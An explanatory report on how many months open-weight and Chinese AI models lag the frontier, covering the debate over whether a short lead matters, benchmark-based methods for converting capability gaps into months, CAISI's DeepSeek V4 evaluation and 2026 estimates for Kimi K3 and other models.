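# How costly it is to lag a few months behind the AI frontier

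## What does it mean to trail the AI frontier by a few months?

The best AI model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best one that the public can use but not download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap was 93 days on 3 December 2026. People disagree about whether three months matter. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026), while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that a lead of a few months decides very little.

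### Basic terms

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. Developers can keep a finished model to themselves, so comparisons usually refer to the public frontier, which counts only models that outsiders can use. A follower's lag is the time between when any model first reaches a level of capability and when one of the follower's models does. If the first model reaches that level in March and a rival's reaches it in June, the rival's lag at that level is three months. A three-month lag can mean a large difference in ability or hardly any, depending on how fast the frontier moved in that time.

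Many of the closest followers build open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can repeat or change the work. Developers rarely release all of this. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls, and customers use it as a service.

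Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, an essay by Schneider and Mittelsteadt from about 2023, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three building blocks of AI. A follower can learn an algorithm from a published paper, but it has to buy or rent compute.

A fast follower is a company or country that lets others reach a new capability first and then quickly copies or matches it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a clear example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about the method. But *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the release itself settled the main open question, whether the approach would work at scale, and that competitors then shifted their effort to a goal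 they knew was achievable. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

### Four kinds of follower

Much of the disagreement about what a lag costs comes from people having different followers in mind.

A firm that uses an older model often pays less, but the model does some tasks worse or not at all. Mozilla judges that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, so the lag matters mainly for longer ones. The firm can also catch up at any time by paying for a closed model.

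A company that builds second-tier models has no such exit. It has already paid for training, and it has to compete with a better product. How much that hurts depends on its customers. Arbel and Tokson report the claim that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch for cost or convenience, but acknowledge that there are arguments on both sides. Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that many people, including him, still pay for the most intelligent model even as open models improve.

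A country without a frontier developer may still use AI about as good as anyone's, because its hospitals and factories can rent foreign models or download open ones. It forgoes the developers' profits and depends on suppliers abroad. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cite a historical precedent for doing well from this position. In the late nineteenth century, the United States trailed Germany in invention but made up for it by training more chemical engineers to apply European discoveries.

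A factory that gets a better tool three months late loses three months of extra output, but an army that gets one late might lose a battle, because its opponent is trying to exploit the gap and may be able to choose when to do so. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson, who quote the remark, answer that this race has no finish line. Weapons have always spread to rivals with the means to build them, and a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering the competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission.

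### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that a short lag does little harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through several steps before it changes anything outside the laboratory.

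The first step, which they call invention, is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which such use spreads, sometimes with changes to laws and to the structure of firms. Invention can be fast, but their argument is about the later steps.

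They begin with uses where mistakes are dangerous. Their earlier work listed about fifty applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution explains much of this. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help in practice.

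Elsewhere, organisation and habit slow adoption. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The main historical comparison is the electric factory. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed in productivity figures, because owners who put electric power into factories designed for steam gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt the factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. AI also needs knowledge that organisations have never written down, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to go through its own trial and error.

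It is unclear how far this carries over, since electrification is only one case and software doesn't require new buildings. The authors reply that adoption means use, not availability, so even when a free product reaches everyone overnight, people still need time to change the way they work. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the wait must be forty years. The working-hours figure is weaker evidence now than it was in 2025, because it predates the coding agents that programmers have since taken up.

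Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about competition to develop AI methods than about competition to deploy products without proper oversight, a problem that regulators have dealt with in aviation, meatpacking and mining. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because careless adoption mostly harms the country that does it. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which set off no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their argument does not cover an army that trails its opponent.

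A month later, in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the claim that even a few months' lead in AGI would be critical. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks, and a common view holds that the first country to build it will dominate the others. They argue that nobody can keep secrets when hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, in private companies rather than government laboratories. Again following Ding, they argue that advantage between great powers depends on which country puts the technology to better use. At the time, they placed Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones in models. They thought the real American advantage lay in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, where they considered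 China well behind.

### What the authors have written since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized the thesis as a causal chain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system itself. They meant this to hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because a better design does not remove an external limit.

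In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made an exception for misuse. They were replying, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of jobs but not their calm about risk. They said they had always made two separate arguments. Slow adoption explains why AI changes the labour market slowly, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reform. The outcome of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They added that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. The short lag that makes a national lead unimportant in their economic argument therefore also limits the time defenders have to prepare.

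*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by Narayanan, reworked the chain into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation, which is the reorganisation of work itself. Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades and says it has not really started, even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. Slow gains in reliability are part of the reason. Narayanan's team tested models that three frontier companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. If that rise was steady, a model three months old would be about one point less reliable than the newest, which is a small loss even for a business that wants to automate a process and cannot tolerate random failures.

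In the keynote, Narayanan also rejected the idea that the first country to pass some capability milestone will gain the economic rewards. But he called the whole framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). This is more guarded than the statement of September 2025, although he still maintained that no event inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. For their first test, they gave AI agents open-ended research problems, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

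### The opposing premise

Those who think a few months could be decisive argue that if AI speeds up AI research, the leader's next model will arrive sooner, and a lead of months might become a lasting advantage. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, raises the prospect that people may soon build a system able to develop its own successor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two automation will raise the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands. On this view, slow adoption by hospitals and factories is irrelevant, because the laboratory is the first to use its own models and has little to reorganise.

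### A constant delay and a growing gap

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. One is the delay in months, and the other is the gap between what two models can do on the same day. If the frontier is at level F(t) in month t and the follower reaches every level L months later, the follower is at F(t − L) and the gap is F(t) − F(t − L). If the frontier rises by a steady two points a month on some scale, a three-month delay produces a constant gap of six points. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", which is roughly this pattern, since the leaders have moved on by the time followers reach their earlier level.

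A constant delay of this sort does an economy little harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow. Factories took forty years to adopt electricity, and three months is 1/160 of that time.

The gap in capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. For example, if the amount of useful research work that a laboratory's AI can do in a day doubles every year, a leader three months ahead can do about 19% more than the follower. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead means the leader can do eight times as much. A buyer of office software might not care about the larger gap, but an army or a network defender facing the leader on a particular day could care a great deal.

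The delay itself may also grow, from three months to six and then to twelve, but only if the leader gains something by being first that the follower does not gain on reaching the same level, such as a larger share of the world's compute. Faster progress at the frontier is not enough, because a follower that reaches the same level can get the same help from its own AI. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns.

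## How is the gap between two models turned into months?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score AI models. To turn scores into a lag like "three months behind", analysts find an earlier model that did as well as the lagging model and look up its release date. The two main methods are threshold crossing, which uses one benchmark at a time, and item response theory, which first merges many benchmarks into a single scale.

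### Threshold crossing

The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured as the time from when a closed model first reaches a threshold score on a benchmark, say 40%, to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same ones when it came out on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 130 days, or 4.3 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* plots these lags for a single benchmark, with one horizontal line for each threshold.

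Analysts often set a threshold every five percentage points, so one strong release can cross several at once. Suppose closed models pass 25% in January and 40% in June, while the best open model stays at 20% until November, when a new one scores 41%. The gap is ten months at the 25% threshold and five months at the 40% threshold. Only the five-month gap measures how far behind the new model is. Averaging in the ten months that users of open models waited for the lower level overstates the new model's lag.

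The method also needs results for all the important models on the same benchmark. If the first closed model able to pass 40% was never tested, the lag is measured from a later model and comes out too short. It comes out too long if the untested model is an open one.

### Item response theory

Few benchmarks have results for every model, and a plain average across several of them can mislead. A model tested only on hard benchmarks will average lower than an equally good model tested on easy ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that averages can fail badly when many results are missing and the tests differ in difficulty, and that the combination adds to the error. The simulations have not yet been checked against detailed real data.

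Item response theory comes from the testing of students, where exam results are used to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. In its simplest form, the probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. Nobody observes either number directly. A computer searches for the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, so a task that defeats most models gets a high δ and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ.

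The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the task's difficulty, δ, cancels out. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. The formula also makes the strong assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking still gets only one θ.

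Some less rigid versions add parameters such as discriminability, which is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones (*Every Eval Ever*, 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, around 40 of them according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which reflects how quickly scores rise with ability.

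### The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its largest open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. A week later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a limited number of outsiders may have seen. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. To place V4 on a longer trend, it fitted the formula above to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, weighting each domain equally.

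It reported ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, or a difference of about 2.3 in θ. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, scored 1260. That 460-point lead means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

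GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4's, which is different from solving 14 times as many tasks. If V4 has a 50% chance on a task, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 61%, and if V4 has 90%, GPT-5.5 has about 99%. The difference matters most on tasks that V4 has a low but realistic chance of solving.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew trend lines through the American and Chinese frontier models. The eight-month figure comes from V4 scoring about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

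These figures also give a rough way to convert points into months. If GPT-5 was at about 800 as well, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points either way, which is only about half a month at that rate. The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by much more.

### Why V4 received three different lags

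DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a shorter lag behind the frontier, about three to six months. DeepSeek based this on reasoning benchmarks, where V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, from late 2025, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. CAISI reviewed all of DeepSeek's published results and found V4 roughly on a par with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

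| Evidence | Models that V4 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as CAISI read them | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Reasoning benchmarks, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes them | Better than GPT-5.2, slightly below GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's own set of benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The two shorter lags rest on the same document, but people can also read it in other ways. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), took it as a concession that V4 was comparable to models about half a year old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the same release a fourth lag, 2.2 months, by matching it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

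Most of the disagreement seems to come from which tests DeepSeek and CAISI chose. When they used the same test, their results were often close. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both gave V4 90%. They differed more on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems. DeepSeek reported 81% and CAISI 74%, but CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' for all models. The large differences between V4 and the American models appeared on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and a cyber benchmark called CTF-Archive-Diamond, and DeepSeek had not reported results for any of these.

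### Objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that those three benchmarks explain the huge difference in Elo scores. The table of results supports their argument. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by between 33 and 39 percentage points on each of the three, and by at most seven on the other six. The three also made up about half the total weight of the nine tests V4 took, because CAISI weights domains equally and cyber and abstract reasoning had one test each.

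This is less damning than it sounds, because several of the other tests were too easy to separate strong models. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so they couldn't have shown a large gap however far apart the models were. If the frontier has moved ahead, the lead should show up on the harder tests.

Brand and Lambert also had more specific complaints:

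- **The cyber score was partly an estimate.** CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory to fill in the rest. This is a real weakness, given how much weight the test carried. Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put V4 and another open model only four to seven months behind in this domain.
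- **CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.** It did so for every model, however. Its scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were also about six points below the official ones, so the change probably didn't single out V4.
- **The test set-up was too simple.** CAISI gave each model a basic agent program and a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Programmers use richer tools, such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them. Brand and Lambert point out that benchmark results of this kind suggest AI can't port an application to another language, when in fact the software project Bun had just been ported with a million lines of changes.

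The last complaint is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores. Its effect on the lag depends on which models would gain most from better tools, which neither side measured. DeepSeek's own coding tests also used a minimal set-up, with a command line and a file editor, so a difference in tools probably isn't why its results looked better.

CAISI had at least ruled out a common source of error, a poor setup. It ran V4 on its own rented processors, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. In July it took the same care with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

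So V4 was probably further behind than DeepSeek's tests suggested, but the eight-month figure is not very firm. Brand and Lambert note that the gap between open and closed models on ECI has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1, though Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in practice than Lambert does.

### Public and private tests

In 2026, the developers of WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, looked for the same pattern across many models by applying threshold crossing to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. From about 110 data points, they found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

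An obvious explanation is training to the test. In the crudest case, the developer fails to filter the benchmark's questions and answers out of the training data. A developer can also leave those out but train the model heavily on similar tasks. This teaches the model something, but its score will exaggerate how well it does on unfamiliar work.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes how the second kind works. Developers now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks in simulated environments. The leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Chinese labs can keep up on a popular benchmark if someone can build an environment that mirrors it. Lambert suspects that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American labs because they want to be seen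 close behind the best closed models. But he calls it naive to attribute their success to this alone. Open models do very badly on a few unfamiliar tests, including WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly well on many others.

Leaked questions don't easily explain CAISI's results either, because V4 did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek may just have put less effort into cyber tasks than into the coding and mathematics tasks it reported results for.

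There are other reasons to be careful with the difference between public and private tests:

- People who run a private benchmark don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often use third-party hosts that promise to keep no data. Some of these hosts run open models badly, because of bugs that are hard to detect. That would lower the open models' scores, mainly on private tests.
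- Some closed developers have had more exposure to the private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and evaluators have to send the semi-private ARC-AGI questions through closed developers' services. If this raised the closed models' scores, their clocks started too early and the measured lag is too long.
- All three of the benchmarks that the study classed as "reasoning" were private. Open models had an especially large lag on them, and it is hard to tell whether the subject or the secrecy was responsible.

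Luck also biases the estimated lag, on public and private tests alike. Scores are partly random, so the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have scored well by luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck and makes the lag look longer.

The data are of mixed quality. Many scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers. Some benchmarks had not covered every important model, so the researchers had to decide whether the first recorded crossing was plausible. They left most of these decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it in some cases, always to include data it had rejected.

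Eight to ten months could therefore overstate the gap on the private tests. But the researchers suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and even private tests favour tasks that are easy to mark, though they present this as speculation.

### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier first matched the follower's best model today. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match today's frontier. In the R1 example, 4.3 months is both the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 came out, and the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview came out.

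Someone deciding whether to wait for an open model wants to know how long one will take to match today's closed models, but that can't be measured until one does. Averaging only the completed cases would make recent lags look far too short, because among the thresholds that closed models crossed three months ago, only those that open models reached within three months would count. The WeirdML analysis therefore assigned each lag to the open model's release date.

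The estimated lag depends on the method used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used early results to estimate the ECI score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. The estimate fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Matching K3 to the weaker model gives a lag of 5.3 months, and matching it to the stronger gives 4.4. scaling01 preferred to fit a smooth line to each country's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. A smooth line is less sensitive to the timing of any one release, but it can hide a real break in the trend, including one caused by K3.

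To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models until it reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The line reached that score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. This projection from past progress could easily be wrong, for example if Chinese developers get more compute or find a better training method.

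The choice of index also matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by the matching method. Agent tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese models have done well, make up more than half of that index's weight. scaling01 considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

### What a month is worth

On CAISI's scale, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in points when the frontier speeds up. If the frontier gains 50 points a month, which is close to the recent American pace, a follower three months behind trails by 150 points, and the leader has 2.4 times the follower's odds of solving a given task. At 100 points a month, a three-month lag would mean a 300-point gap and 5.6 times the odds.

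Companies improve at different rates, so the same lag in months can mean a different gap in capability. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's best models were gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI's about 14. At those rates, a model four months behind Anthropic would trail by about eight points, while one four months behind OpenAI would trail by about five. Epoch AI puts the average deficit of open models in early 2026 at eight points and compares it to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

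The lag in months can also shrink when the follower isn't catching up. A deficit of 300 points on CAISI's scale is a six-month lag if the frontier has been gaining 50 points a month, but a three-month lag if it has been gaining 100. If the frontier speeds up from 50 to 100 points a month and the follower stays 300 points behind, the reported lag will gradually fall by half, even though the leader's advantage on any given task is as large as before.

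## How far behind are the followers now?

Raschka's 93 days is one of several estimates of how far behind followers were in 2026, and these range from about one month to eight. The estimates rely on different tests and compare different followers. Some give the lag on a single day, while others average it over months or years.

| Date | Follower | Source and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days (64 on release) |
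| 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Raschka, same index | 177 days (175 on release) |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, furniture-assembly test | about 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, own benchmarks | about 6 months |
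| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, own benchmarks | about 8 months |
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models, against American ones | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months on average |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, has no general figure newer than May, so Raschka's figures are the most recent.

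### What the 93 days mean

Raschka measured the lag for each major open-weight model as the time from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well to when the open model's weights were published. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. By then, the frontier model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

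A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to more than six months by the day before K3.1 Pro's release, and it averaged nearly five months between the two releases.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The lag at release was 52 days if counted from that day.

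People waiting for an open model faced a longer delay than any of these figures. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro passed it on the Progress Index. Unless another open model matched Fable 5 sooner, anyone who wanted to download a model that good had to wait until 4 November, almost five months.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. Amazon released it on 1 December with a score of 323, which Fable 5 had reached in June. Eleven days before the release, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance that customers want. Ergo partly fills that gap.

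### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1

The first open models were far behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* compares each generation on the average of four benchmarks, scaled so the best result of each era counts as 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 40, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, and the two analyses disagree about how close Llama 3.1 came to it. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, which is the time between the two models' releases. But on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. That is a lag of more than seven months. R1, which lagged o1-preview by 130 days, followed V3 within a month.

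### Kimi K3 and the reaction to it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. It immediately ranked first in a web-page coding ranking based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and 7 days old.

The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that the lag was six to eight months.

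Others thought the lag had shrunk but not disappeared. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. This was fewer months than before, thezvi wrote, "but the months are denser now", since each brings more progress.

Moonshot's own results show why people could disagree so much. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, while none tested cyber skills or very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 got about 39% right, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models got close to 90%. K3 also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, although that model was seven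 months old. This puts K3 more than seven months behind the frontier at hard mathematics, even though it was ahead at designing web pages.

It was fair to say that K3 had caught up in coding, but not overall. Its estimated lag on ECI was near the short end of the range for Chinese models since 2023.

### Is the gap closing?

The size of the lag depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it shrank quickly in the middle of 2026. In June, yaroslavvb estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, and in July, scaling01 estimated that K3 was less than two months behind. When K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, it scored 55, above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. According to Willison, no open model had come so close before.

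By 4 December K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from version to version, so the October and December scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, a follower that looks almost level just after its own release can look far behind once the leaders release new models.

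CAISI's estimates also fell, from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The Progress Index shows no clear trend in the lag. Its release-day lags for four leading open models were 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 in November 2026. The lag has fallen since January 2025, but the latest figure is only a week shorter than the first.

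On ECI, the lag of open models has held steady or grown slightly. Epoch AI found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. The capability gap went from seven points to eight. The difference could easily be noise, since the 2026 average covers only five months.

The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When it instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

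A six-month lag fits the eight-point gap better. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

Chinese models' lag behind American models on ECI has shrunk unevenly since 2024. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. Epoch AI put the shortest lag at four months, but in December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. K3 then reduced the lag again.

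Chinese models were seven months behind on average and open models only three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The averages differ partly because some of the best open models before 2025 were American, including Llama 3.1. The two calculations also treated ties differently. For the national comparison, Epoch AI counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

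If the trends up to July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on ECI, according to scaling01's projections. The skills that dominate the Intelligence Index, agent work and short coding tasks, are also the easiest to train for. The evidence therefore suggests that followers have got much closer to the frontier on popular kinds of coding and agent work, but have stayed roughly as far behind on everything else.

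### Lags by country

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* compared countries in the second half of 2025, when GPT-5 was the leading model. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), China was 5.3 months behind the United States, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, the United Kingdom 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6.

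Each of these figures is based on the country's single best model, so one good release could change a country's position immediately. According to Calcalist, China's best was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and Israel's was Jamba Large 1.7, from AI21 Labs. The figures are now about a year old. GPT-5 had been out for only a few months at the time, so Israel's 11.6-month lag presumably refers to an older frontier model that Jamba matched.

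A country's lag in building models is a poor guide to how much it uses them. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest adoption rates in the same half-year, 64% and 61%, according to a later Microsoft report (2026), though neither was among the seven model-building countries. South Korea was only 5.9 months behind in building models, but its adoption rate was 31%, below Israel's 36%.

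France's lag matches Epoch AI's data on Mistral, the best-known European developer. In Epoch's October 2025 table, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.2 on ECI, slightly below o1-preview. Mistral released it in May 2025, almost eight months after o1-preview, and OpenAI's o3 was already ten points ahead.

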